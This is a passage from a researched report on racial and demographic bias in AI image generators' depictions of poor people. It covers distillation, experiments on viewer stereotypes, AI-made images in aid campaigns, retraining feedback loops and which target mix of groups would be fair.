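Distillation trains a fast "student" model to imitate a slower "teacher". *A Decomposable Probe for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (Mu, 2026) reports that this cuts the work from about 50 runs of the network to between one and eight, and that lower variety is a known drawback. Distillation changes the network itself, unlike running an ordinary model for fewer steps, which reduced bias in the experiments by Roos and colleagues. Pfrommer and colleagues note that a student trained on guided pictures also inherits any skew that guidance introduced.

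Much of the loss of variety seems to happen at the start of generation. Distilled models fix the broad structure of a picture in their first step, while ordinary models need about 30% of their steps, according to *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025). A distilled model therefore has little chance to develop different structures from different starting noises. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation. Adding a small component that affected only the first step, without changing the distilled model's weights, raised variety above the level of the 28-step teacher model. The component was less than 0.005% of the model's size.

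The training method also affects how much variety a model keeps. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) compared two methods, DMD2 and MeanFlow, at the same guidance strength. DMD2, which trains the student model to match the overall mix of finished pictures, lost variety in the later part of training, while MeanFlow kept it. Stronger guidance made the loss of variety worse but did not fully explain it.

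These studies of distillation measured the overall visual variety of the pictures, not the variety of people in them. A student model could lose variety in camera angles and backgrounds but keep the same mix of people. But if the scene influences who appears, a model that always starts with the same dusty street may generate fewer kinds of people.

### One picture at a time

An auditor who generates a thousand pictures can see the whole mix, but a user who wants an illustration may look at only one. In the worked example, the unguided generator has a 40% chance of showing a poor person from outside the largest group. Guidance at w = 2 cuts that chance to about 2%, and the user can't tell this from a single picture.

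Asking for more pictures helps less when the default is strong. The chance that at least one of four pictures shows someone from outside the largest group is 87% without guidance and 7% with it. Users often generate several candidates to see alternatives, according to *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026), but in distilled models different starting noises can still give very similar pictures. A user who rejects a picture of a ragged man on a dusty street may get another one like it.

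## Do generated images strengthen stereotypes in viewers and in later models?

A user who asks for "a poor person" and gets a ragged man on a dusty street may put the picture in a slideshow, news story or fundraising appeal. Viewers may come to believe that more poor people look like that. A developer may also collect the picture from the web and use it to train a later model. Researchers have studied both effects, but mostly with pictures of workers and faces rather than poor people.

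### Showing people generated faces

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested viewers with pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures, although only 44.3% of American financial managers are men of any race. In each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six real people and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at the generated managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the trials. A control group looked at fractals (abstract geometric patterns) instead. The table shows how often participants chose each kind of person.

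| Person chosen | Before AI pictures | After AI pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

The share of white men rose by 5.8 points after the AI pictures and fell by 1.1 points after the fractals. The difference is about 7 points, or 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's d), with a confidence interval of 1 to 13 points, so the true effect could be very small. The study had 100 participants, apparently including the control group. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave a similar result.

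Participants picked the person most likely to be a manager and didn't estimate the share of managers who are white men, so their answers don't show what they believed about the profession. Some may also have taken the pictures as a hint about the expected answer, since the pictures appeared between two rounds of the same question.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, ran four preregistered experiments in which American residents looked at six generated pictures, described the person in each, and then estimated a percentage. In one experiment, the pictures showed chefs, dietitians or journalists. Some participants saw six white people, others saw one person from each of six racial groups, and all of them estimated what percentage of Americans in that job are white. The other experiments asked about the share of workers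 in three jobs who are men, the share of Middle Eastern men with beards, and the share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

The stereotyped pictures raised the estimates for three of the four questions, but not for the share of white people in a job, which is the question closest to who is poor. The more varied pictures lowered the estimates for all four. The researchers planned their sample to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller effect on the race question. In their written results, they report which differences were statistically significant but not how large they were.

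AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as less biased, but they compared them with the estimates of people who had seen no pictures, not with the true percentages. If most American journalists are white, a set of pictures with one white journalist in six could make a viewer's estimate less accurate. The experiments are good evidence that people adjust their estimates towards the mix they have just seen, whether or not that mix is accurate.

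### Does it help to know that an AI made the picture?

AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that an AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

Glickman and Sharot found that the source did matter in a different task. They first had 50 people judge whether groups of 12 faces looked sadder or happier on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose "sad" for 65% of new groups. New participants then judged each group before seeing the network's answer. These initial judgments were "sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last.

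Participants who instead saw other people's answers showed no such increase. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, the figure reached only 55% in the last block. Glickman and Sharot suggest that people learned more from the network when they knew it was an AI because they expected it to be better at the task.

The label may have made no difference for pictures of journalists because viewers have less reason to treat such a picture as an expert opinion. Knowing that an AI was involved did not protect people from its influence in either study, so an "AI-generated" label on a picture of a poor person may do little to stop viewers from learning the stereotype.

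### How long does the effect last?

Glickman and Sharot measured choices soon after exposure and say that nobody yet knows how long the change lasts. AlDahoul and colleagues also asked their questions right after showing the pictures. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues tested people again three days later, but with ordinary Google search results rather than generated pictures.

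The 423 participants came from a nationally representative American sample. One group searched for 22 occupations on Google Images and uploaded a picture of each. Another searched for the same occupations on Google News and uploaded written descriptions. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants rated the gender they associated with each occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

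On average, associations were 0.06 stronger in the picture group, regardless of direction, than in the text and control groups, which did not differ from each other. The maximum strength on this scale is 1. Some ratings differed much more, such as the one for "model", which was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

One reason is that text can leave out a person's gender, but this does not seem to be the only reason. When Guilbeault and colleagues looked only at uploads that showed or mentioned a gender, the associations were still stronger after pictures (0.41) than after text (0.35).

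Participants gave these ratings during the search task and afterwards took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how readily people link men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group scored 0.11 higher than the control group on the test's standard scale. Its score was also 0.05 higher than the text group's, but that difference could have been due to chance. Three days later, only the picture group still scored significantly higher than the control group.

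Guilbeault and colleagues call the findings from this test suggestive, partly because psychologists disagree about its reliability. The three-day result is therefore weak evidence that viewing pictures has a lasting effect, and it concerns automatic associations rather than stated beliefs about a job. It also followed a long session of active searching, whereas someone scrolling past an appeal may see the picture for a second or two. But that person may see similar pictures for years, which an experiment this short cannot reproduce.

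### From financial managers to poor people

None of these experiments showed participants a picture of a poor person or asked about welfare. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures with SDXL from a prompt built around the word "poor", but did not use them in the survey experiments. Their classifier labelled most of the people in these pictures as Black, whereas white people were the largest group in the pictures for "winner", "intelligent" and "beautiful".

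Six such pictures would plausibly raise a viewer's estimate of how many poor people are Black, since people adjusted their estimates of men in a profession or of beards in much the same way. This is less certain because estimates of the share of white people in a job did not clearly rise. Viewers may also have firmer beliefs about poverty than about the number of male tailors, so a few pictures would change their minds less.

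Someone could come to believe that more poor people are Black without changing their view of how much help poor people should get. To test whether generated pictures affect attitudes to welfare, researchers could randomly assign people to see pictures of poor people with lighter or darker skin, then ask about their support for a particular benefit, both immediately and some weeks later. They would have to check that the clothes and surroundings stayed the same, because a generator may change those along with the skin colour.

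### Which pictures people choose to publish

Somebody usually has to choose a generated picture before it can influence the public or another model. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports on five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. Participants were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when more of the available AI-made pictures were stereotyped. That would happen even if people chose at random, but participants' existing biases also affected their choices.

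People who were made aware of the stereotypes still chose those they considered harmless, though awareness could lead them to avoid those they considered harmful. A warning about stereotypes might therefore have little effect on a fundraiser, who may think a picture of a poor, thin child in torn clothes helps the child.

### AI-made poverty in aid campaigns

Some aid organisations already use such pictures. In 2023, Arsenii Alenichev tried to make Midjourney reverse the roles of charity photography. He later collected more than 100 AI-generated images from social media campaigns against hunger and sexual violence. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) call the practice "poverty porn 2.0" in their *Lancet Global Health* editorial, *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*.

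According to DESIblitz, a news site, the collection includes children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek. Alenichev told reporters that the pictures "replicate the visual grammar of poverty", such as cracked earth and children with empty plates. Charity photographers had used the same visible markers for decades.

The collection doesn't establish how common the practice is. PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) describes generated images as "rapidly replacing" photography of extreme poverty, but a hundred examples can't show that without a count of the photographs agencies still publish. Noah Arnold of Fairpicture, a Swiss organisation that promotes ethical pictures in development work, said that some organisations actively use AI pictures and others are experimenting with them, according to Down's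 *Guardian* report, *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies* (2025).

Down gives consent and cost as the main motives for using generated images. Consent is a serious reason when the subject is sexual violence, because a photograph could identify a survivor and endanger her, while a generated face need not belong to anyone. Cost matters because many aid budgets have shrunk. Health Action International accepts that saving money could be a defence during such unprecedented cuts, but objects that the campaigns returned to the old stereotypes.

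Neither motive explains the cracked earth or the empty plates, because an agency that wants to protect a girl's identity or save the price of a flight could just as well generate a picture of her doing her homework. A post on the blog redasadki.me therefore attributes the problem to the aid sector's "colonial mindset" rather than to the software.

A finished picture does not show whether the stereotype came from the prompt or the generator. The person who wrote the prompt may have asked for cracked earth, or the generator may have added it to a request for a hungry child. Either way, somebody at the agency approved the result. Alenichev's collection would be better evidence about generators' defaults if it included the prompts.

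Agencies can also buy such pictures ready-made. Particle.news' *AI ‘Poverty Porn’ Spreads From Stock Sites to Aid Campaigns* names Adobe Stock and Freepik among the marketplaces that list photorealistic scenes of poverty and conflict. Executives describe the platforms as marketplaces that must follow the law, which leaves the choice of pictures to sellers and buyers. The outlet also reports that the United Nations removed a video mixing real footage with AI-generated re-enactments of sexual violence.

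Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, points out that stock sites clearly mark these pictures as AI-made, so buyers know what they are getting. Benest, deputy executive director of the International Broadcasting Trust, finds this more alarming because it means there is a market for them.

The labels would help developers keep generated pictures out of a training set. But a buyer can post a picture elsewhere without its label, perhaps with a caption about hunger or poverty. It could then become one of the fairly few training pictures from which a generator learns what "a poor person" looks like.

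### Retraining a generator on its own pictures

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, measured how the people in a generator's pictures change when it is trained on its own output. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate pictures from a fixed set of captions, trained it further on those pictures, and repeated the process for ten rounds. Before and after the ten rounds, they generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, using prompts that didn't mention gender, and counted the men and women with a classifier.

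Retraining generally shifted the images towards women, even in occupations where the original model's images already showed mostly women. It would therefore have weakened the stereotype for jobs that started out mostly male and strengthened it for those that started out mostly female. If the loop had exaggerated whichever gender was in the majority, the mostly male jobs would have become more male.

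The pictures became more saturated with each round, and Hu and colleagues proposed that this changed the gender mix because the model associates strong colours with women. When they reduced the saturation after each round, the gender mix in most occupations moved back towards the original. The experiment did not measure race or skin tone, but a drift in colour could also affect a skin-tone measurement, even if the generator kept producing the same kinds of people.

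The retraining also reduced the variety of the images. One measure of variety fell four times as fast as when the researchers trained the model further on real photographs, and the images lost objects and fine details that the captions did not mention. If this also happened with pictures of poor people, the pictures might lose incidental details, such as a phone or a bookshelf, that make a scene less stereotyped.

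Bohacek and Farid (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, found a more drastic loss of quality. They started with 900 faces, 30 for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and three age groups, and retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 for five rounds. By the fifth round the model's faces were badly distorted, even when only one in 30 of the training faces was generated and the rest were real. Retraining on real faces alone did not cause this distortion. When more than a tenth of the training faces were generated, the model's faces also looked very similar to each other.

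Their prompts always named the person's age, race and gender, so the experiment can't show whether defaults became more skewed. It also involved intensive retraining on a tiny set of pictures, which is very different from adding some generated pictures to a collection of billions. Developers would notice distorted faces and not release the model, but they would more easily miss that a model draws fewer kinds of people if the faces still look good.

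A recent result for text supports this concern. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) retrained language models on short biographies written by models. Differences between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs of declining quality appeared, and sometimes while the models were getting better at predicting text. The effect was strongest when each model learned from its own output. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) also reports that successive rounds of training on model output can reduce the representation of minorities, even when the original data is unbiased.

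### Cases with little or no amplification

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, found that training on generated pictures had no consistent effect on bias in later models, although they had expected it to increase. They took about 2.8 million captioned pictures, replaced between 20% and 100% of them with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions, and trained a model to match pictures with text. As the share of generated pictures rose, the model's performance gap widened between age groups, narrowed between men and women, and stayed the same between people with lighter and darker skin. About half of the tests showed no clear trend.

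They also trained two captioning models on a smaller collection. For each, they measured how much more easily a classifier could guess a person's skin tone from the model's captions than from human ones, with direct mentions removed. When generated pictures replaced all the real ones, this score rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for one model and stayed at 2.2 for the other.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixed results. First, the original pictures were already very unbalanced, so replacing them with equally unbalanced pictures would change little. In one sample, 3,166 showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin. Second, Stable Diffusion blurred many faces, which may have kept the models from learning about gender or age. Newer generators draw clearer faces, so this protection has probably weakened. The experiment covered a single round of training, and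 its models label or match pictures instead of drawing them, so it is only indirect evidence about future generators.

Demographic drift can also occur without retraining. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had one model generate a picture of a person and another describe it in up to 60 words. The first model then generated a new picture from the description, and the cycle repeated. The people tended to become younger, and in pictures of emotions a larger share also became female. The researchers told the describing model to focus on the activity or emotion and ignore other aspects, so it probably often left out the person's age, and the generator had to fill it in from its defaults.

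### What would make the loop run away?

If each model reproduces the proportions in its training data, repeatedly training new models on earlier models' output changes those proportions only by chance. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), which studies models whose predictions later become training data, concludes that bias stays under control when each model is about as biased as its training data, and that a larger share of human-made labels makes the process more stable.

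The network that classified faces as sad or happy shows how a model can fail this condition. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", its answers had the same 3-point bias. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it classified every face as sad. The faces did not help predict those labels, so "sad" was always the better guess. A generator that draws samples in proportion to its training pictures would not exaggerate a majority like this, but strong guidance can push its output towards one kind of picture.

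A simple model shows how this exaggeration would combine with the number of real pictures left. Suppose that generated pictures make up a fraction α of the training pictures that match a prompt, and that each new generator shows the largest group d percentage points more often than its own training pictures do. If the real pictures keep the same mix, the output eventually settles at

E = d / (1 − α)

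points above the group's share of the real pictures. This is because the generated pictures raise the group's share of the training set by αE, and the generator adds another d. With d at 5 points, E is 6.25 points when a fifth of the matching pictures are generated, 10 when half are, and 25 when four fifths are. If no real pictures remain, the group's share grows with every round until it reaches 100%.

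For poverty, α is the share of generated pictures among those captioned as showing poor people. It could be high even if generated pictures are a small part of the whole collection, because agencies and stock sellers can generate hundreds of pictures of hungry children in the time a photographer needs to reach one village. For poverty, d is unknown, and a colour drift like the one in Hu and colleagues' experiment could make it negative for some groups. But stock sites mark their AI-made pictures, so researchers could begin by counting how many results for "poverty" carry that mark.

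## Which mix of people would be a fair answer?

Suppose a thousand users type "a poor person" and each gets one picture. A target distribution is the mix of people that should appear in those thousand pictures, according to some rule.

Researchers who set a target have mostly chosen between two rules. Smith and colleagues call them demographic parity, which gives every group an equal share, and proportional representation, which matches real-world figures. Proportional representation is ambiguous for poverty, because a generator could match the poor people of the user's country, the poor people of the world, or everyone in the user's country. A developer could also reverse the stereotype on purpose.

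### Four targets for an American user

The first two columns of the table show each group's share of the whole population and of people below the official poverty line, taken from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Poverty in the United States* report for 2024. The third gives each of the six groups the same share. There is no standard way to reverse a stereotype, so the last column uses a simple rule. If a group's share of poor people is twice its share of the population, the rule halves its population share, then rescales all the groups' shares to add up to 100%.

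| Group | Match poor Americans | Match all Americans | Equal shares | Reverse the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | 40.6% | 57.2% | 16.7% | 69.5% |
| Hispanic (any race) | 28.7% | 20.3% | 16.7% | 12.4% |
| Black | 23.4% | 13.6% | 16.7% | 6.8% |
| Asian | 4.9% | 7.0% | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Two or more races | 3.9% | 3.1% | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 2.2% | 1.2% | 16.7% | 0.6% |

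The first two columns add up to slightly more than 100% because some people belong to two of the groups, such as those who are both Black and Hispanic.

Depending on the answer, non-Hispanic White people could make up anywhere from a sixth to more than two thirds of the people pictured. If a generator's pictures matched the mix of poor Americans, it would have to change the racial or ethnic group of about 19 in every 100 people to match all Americans, or about 40 to show each group equally.

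The table has no column for the world's poor because the World Bank reports poverty by country and region, not by race or skin tone. Most people below its extreme poverty line live in sub-Saharan Africa, so an image generator that matched the world's poor would show mostly Black people and few white people. Calculating exact percentages would require deciding how to sort the people of Nigeria, India and Yemen into categories designed for the American census.

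### The most poor people and the highest poverty rate

Non-Hispanic white people are the largest group among the poor in the United States, even though they have one of the lowest poverty rates, because the white population is so much larger than the others. Their poverty rate was 7.6% in 2024, compared with 18.4% for Black people and 19.3% for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

These facts are easy to confuse. UC Davis' *How do race and Hispanic origin relate to poverty?* (2025) correctly puts the number of poor white people who are not Hispanic at 14.6 million, but wrongly adds that this is more than all other groups combined. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 35.9 million poor people in total, which leaves about 21 million in the other groups.

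The two facts are linked by a formula:

P(group | poor) = P(group) × P(poor | group) / P(poor)

A group's share of poor people equals its share of the population times its poverty rate, divided by the national poverty rate. For Black Americans, this gives 13.6% × 18.4% / 10.6%, or 23.6%, which matches the published 23.4% apart from rounding.

A group's share of the poor equals its share of the population only if its poverty rate equals the national rate. A generator's images of poor people can therefore match the makeup of both the poor and the general population only if every group has the same poverty rate. When the rates differ, better technology cannot make the images match both.

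Equal shares conflict with the facts even more. American Indians and Alaska Natives make up 1.2% of the population, and 10.6% of Americans are poor. Even if every member of this group were poor and the national rate stayed the same, they would make up only about 11% of the poor, well below the sixth that equal shares would give them.

Pictures of poor people also can't show a group's poverty rate, however accurate the mix. A viewer who sees a Black person in 23% of the pictures might conclude that most Black Americans are poor, though about 82% are not. To learn the rate, the viewer would also need to see how often Black people appear among those who are not poor.

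### The case for each target

Images that match the mix of poor people in the user's country follow the prompt most literally, since this amounts to picking at random from the people who fit the description. They should also mislead viewers least if, as AlDahoul and colleagues found, viewers adjust their estimates towards the mix they have just seen. But Black people would still make up a far larger share of the poor people shown than of the population. Someone who needs one poor character for a children's book may also not care about national statistics.

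Pictures of "a poor person" that matched the general population would no longer link poverty to race. If the developer used the same mix for "a rich person", Black people would appear equally often in both sets, and neither set would associate them with wealth or poverty. But the pictures would also hide a real inequality, since the poverty rate of Black Americans is more than twice that of non-Hispanic white Americans.

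The case for equal shares is strongest for small groups. If a generator matched the makeup of the American poor, a user who asked for four pictures would have about a 9% chance of seeing at least one American Indian or Alaska Native. With equal shares, the chance would be about 52%. Equal shares also require no census data, so they can be used for fictional scenes and countries with poor statistics. Smith and colleagues cite several studies that explicitly aim for an even split, but they complain that one group of audits does so without good justification.

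The mix of people among the world's poor is a reasonable target when neither the prompt nor the user's location suggests a country. But it would not suit an American teacher preparing a lesson on local poverty. Images based on it would also repeat the association between Africa and poverty that aid workers have criticised for decades.

A reversal makes sense as a correction for what viewers see elsewhere. Suppose a quarter of the pictures of poor people that someone sees come from magazines like those Gilens studied, in which 62% of the poor were Black, and the rest come from a generator. For Black people to make up 23.4% of the poor across all these pictures, they should make up only about 10.5% of the poor in the generated ones. If half the pictures came from the magazines, the overall share would be 31% even if the generator never drew a poor Black person. The right correction depends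 on what each viewer has seen, which a developer can't know. A strong reversal would also remove most of the poor Black and Hispanic people, whom the stereotype harms, from the pictures.

For pictures that readers will treat as information, such as news and textbook illustrations, it seems best to match the mix of poor people in the place described. Accuracy matters less for an invented character, so showing each group equally often or matching the general population would do little harm.

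### Which groups should count?

With equal shares, the result depends on how someone draws up the list of groups. If a developer merges the two smallest groups in the table, each group's share rises from 16.7% to 20%. If the developer divides Asian Americans into people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino, Korean and Vietnamese descent, the list has ten groups, and Asian Americans' total share rises from a sixth of the pictures to half. The census-based targets avoid this weakness because splitting a group leaves its total share unchanged.

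Even the official categories need interpretation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026), federal surveys ask about Hispanic origin separately from race and have let respondents choose more than one race since 2002. A classifier sees only a generated face, so an audit might not reproduce the census categories even if the generator matched them perfectly.

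More detailed targets may also become harder to calculate. *We Know What Works to Reduce Wide Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (2026), a post by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, reports that under a June 2026 Commerce Department order, the Census Bureau may protect respondents' privacy only with methods such as rounding and combining categories. The think tank expects this to reduce the detail available, especially for small places and groups.

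Race is only one part of the mix. According to the Congressional Research Service, the poverty rate in 2025 was 11.1% for women and 9.2% for men, and about 47% of poor Americans either had a job during the year or lived with a relative who did. A generator could match every percentage in the table's first column and still mislead viewers by drawing every poor person as a beggar.

### Which poverty line, place and year?

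The United States has two main poverty measures. The official one compares a family's cash income before tax with a threshold that is the same across the country, about $32,970 for a family of four in 2025. The Supplemental Poverty Measure also counts tax credits and benefits such as food assistance, subtracts taxes, medical costs and work expenses, and adjusts its thresholds for local housing costs.

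The choice of measure changes who counts as poor. With the 2024 supplemental rates, the formula gives a Hispanic share of the poor of about 32%, compared with 29% under the official measure. The Asian share is about 7% instead of 5%, the white share 39% instead of 41%, and the Black share 22% instead of 23%. These estimates are approximate, partly because the government reissued the thresholds behind the supplemental rates in July 2026 after finding coding errors, according to the U.S. Census Bureau.

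Whether children or older people have the higher poverty rate depends on the measure. Under the official measure for 2025, children had the highest rate of any age group, at 13.4%, compared with 9.8% for people aged 65 and over. Under the supplemental measure, the rate for children was also 13.4%, but the rate for older people was 15.4%, largely because they pay more for medical care. A generator that seldom drew poor people as old would look less accurate under the supplemental measure.

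Even published comparisons can mix official and supplemental poverty rates. The UC Davis page lists the supplemental rate of 11.5% for white people of any origin alongside official rates for the other groups. The official rate for white people was 9.2%.

National and global poverty lines are far apart. An American living alone on less than about $45 a day is officially poor, while the World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3.00 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. At the Bank's highest line, $8.30 a day, more of the world's poor live in South Asia than in sub-Saharan Africa. Raising the line would therefore change who appears in a representative set of images, as well as how many people count as poor.

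The user's country may also be the wrong place to match. A journalist in Oslo who wants to illustrate a story about drought in Malawi needs pictures of Malawians. If a generator applied the American mix everywhere, about four in ten of the poor people in its pictures of Malawi would be white. A sensible rule would choose the place first and then the person, but the prompt "a poor person" doesn't name a place. National targets also fit less well as the place gets smaller. Between 2023 and 2025, the poverty rate averaged 19.6% in Louisiana and 5.4% in New Hampshire.

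The racial and ethnic mix of poor Americans changes little from one year to the next. The Hispanic poverty rate fell from 15.1% in 2024 to 13.9% in 2025, but combining the 2025 rates with the 2024 population shares gives a poor population that is about 42% white, 28% Hispanic, 23% Black and 5% Asian. These shares are within two percentage points of those in the table. The mix can change more over decades. Black people made up 29% of poor Americans in the figures Gilens used for his study of news magazines from 1988 to 1992, compared with 23% in 2024.

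### Targets hidden in bias scores

An audit that reports only a bias score still depends on a choice of target, because the score needs a point that counts as unbiased. Choosing that point involves a judgment about what the pictures should look like. In the formula that Seshadri and colleagues used, for example, an even split between men and women counts as zero bias, even for a job that is 90% female in reality.

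Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MineTheGap*, tried to measure bias without listing groups in advance. Ideally, they would have compared the generated pictures with the mix people expect, but they describe that mix as unknown. They asked a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write variations on the prompt instead. A matching model then compared every variation with every picture and gave each pair a similarity value. The bias score is

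score = ½ × (T + I) / M

To calculate T, the program finds the picture most similar to each text variation, then takes the 20th percentile of those similarities. A low T means that many variations have no similar picture. To calculate I, the program finds the text most similar to each picture and takes the same percentile, so a low I means that many pictures resemble none of the texts. M, the average similarity over all pairs, makes scores for different prompts comparable. A lower score means more bias.

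The method can find defaults that nobody thought to look for. All three generators tested produced mostly images of women for "a photo of a nurse". Most of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images were also black and white, and FLUX.1 Schnell's often showed the nurses in masks. An audit limited to race and gender would have missed the lack of color and the masks.

However, the language model's variations now serve as the target. Suppose that its 20 variations on "a poor person" include beggars, slums and torn clothes but no tidy kitchens. A generator could then leave out tidy kitchens without getting a worse score. If it drew many of them, those images might match none of the variations, and the generator could score as more biased for avoiding the stereotype. *MineTheGap* did not test this prompt, but its formula allows this result.

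The score also depends more on coverage than on proportions. A variation about an old white woman needs only one good match, so T would be nearly the same whether she appeared in one picture out of 20 or in ten. Because T is a 20th percentile, a generator could also miss two or three of the 20 variations without lowering T much.

The researchers used a more explicit target in their validation test. For each of a set of occupations, they replaced the free variations with 15 combinations of gender and race, then scored portraits from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The resulting ranking of occupations had a correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement) with a ranking based on how unbalanced each job is in American labour statistics. Air-conditioning installer was the most gender-biased job on both lists. This supports the score as a measure of imbalance. But each of the 15 combinations has the same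 weight, however rare it is in the job, so a generator that accurately reproduced a very male workforce would count as biased.

Maurya and colleagues measured only the gap in average skin tone between their high-income and low-income portraits, so they didn't have to choose among the targets in the table. But a gap of zero still counts as unbiased under this measure. A generator that showed the real mix of Americans at each income level would probably have a gap, since Black people make up about 23% of poor Americans and 12% of those who are not poor.

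The whole measured gap in skin tone counts as bias if a generator should match the general population regardless of the income in the prompt. If it should instead match the actual poor population, only the part of the gap that exceeds the real difference counts. Census figures can't show how large that part is, because they record race and not skin tone.

An auditor who sets a target mix must also decide how far a generator can deviate from it and still pass. Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", which specifies an ideal mix, from "threshold fairness", which also sets a maximum acceptable deviation, and they found many studies that specify only the ideal mix. A threshold has to allow for chance. If a generator's true share of Black people among the poor were exactly 23.4%, about 95% of batches of 100 pictures would contain between 15 and 32 Black people. That range includes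 the 17 expected under equal shares, so an auditor could not reliably tell from the count in one batch which of the two targets the generator matched. Reducing the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 275 pictures.

### What mix do users want?

Smith and colleagues cite interviews, focus groups and other user studies in which participants recognised stereotypes in generated pictures, including ones about socioeconomic status, and called them disparaging or harmful. These studies help show what people object to. But someone who dislikes pictures that show poor people only as dark-skinned might prefer the real mix, equal shares or a reversal of the stereotype.

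A survey could show each participant several sets of 20 pictures, each made to a different target mix of people, and ask which set best answers "a poor person". The clothes and settings would have to be the same across sets so that they didn't influence the choice. It would also help to ask separately what mix participants expect, which set they would use and which they consider fair. A fundraiser, for example, may expect stereotyped pictures and use them because donors recognise them, but still think them unfair.

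The results would probably depend on the country and the purpose. People in India and Norway have different poor populations in mind, and the same person may want an accurate mix for a news report and a varied one for a game. An average across all users could produce a mix that few would choose. If most of those surveyed were not poor, the average would also give little weight to poor people's answers, so the survey should report those answers separately.

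## Can one picture of a poor person avoid offending every group?

A target distribution covers a thousand pictures, but a user who wants an illustration usually needs only one, and it has to show somebody. A simple argument concludes that no choice is neutral:

1. A picture of one person cannot show how poverty is spread across a population.
2. Viewers who can see the person's face will take the person to belong to some group.
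3. Whichever group it is, somebody can reasonably object to its being the face of poverty.

If all three premises hold, every picture of a poor person with a visible face is open to a reasonable objection.

A picture of several people may get around the first premise by including a mix of groups, but it doesn't give users what they asked for if they requested one poor person. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote 100 prompts to reduce stereotyping, and the new pictures often showed several people instead of one. Blending many faces into one doesn't work either, because without an explanation a viewer would just see one person's face. When Ding and colleagues used their composite portraits in a survey, they told participants that each one combined more than 1,000 generated pictures.

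The second premise holds for most photographic faces, and viewers may assign a group even with little evidence. *Black or White but Never Neutral* (Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater, 2021) tested how readers interpret the yellow emoji that appear when a writer has not picked a skin tone. Its 488 participants, native English speakers in London who identified as Black or white, read social media posts and judged the writer's ethnicity. Both groups associated the yellow emoji with a white writer, and white participants did so more strongly. The study covered only two ethnic groups and asked about writers, not people in pictures, so it is indirect evidence about generated images.

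### Four possible faces

The third premise is easiest to test with particular people. A picture of a Black man repeats an association between Black people and poverty that American news magazines exaggerated and that also appears in SDXL's pictures. Bianchi and colleagues cite research in which stereotyped images of Black masculinity provoked anxiety and hostility and increased support for violence against Black men. A picture of a tired man in a worn coat may not have the same effect as one of a "thug", another prompt they used. But leaving Black people out is also a problem, given their higher poverty rate in the United States.

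A picture of a white woman outside a farmhouse in Kentucky would show someone from the largest racial group among poor Americans. Critics could object that it hides racial inequality in poverty rates, or that it mocks poor white people. If the generator gives her missing teeth and a rusting trailer, the picture repeats a stereotype used to ridicule poor white people, and some viewers may feel freer to laugh because she is white. Researchers don't seem to have asked poor white people in rural areas about such pictures, so nobody knows how common either objection is.

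Some evidence on depicting a South Asian child comes from *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), which reports on focus groups in which 36 participants from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh discussed generated pictures. One participant had hoped the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" would produce markets, frescoes and old woodwork, but got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws". Others complained that the media show everyone in South Asia living in slums. They were objecting to poverty in pictures whose prompts had not mentioned it. The researchers warn that their participants may largely come from the urban upper class. A poor family in Peshawar might object to other things.

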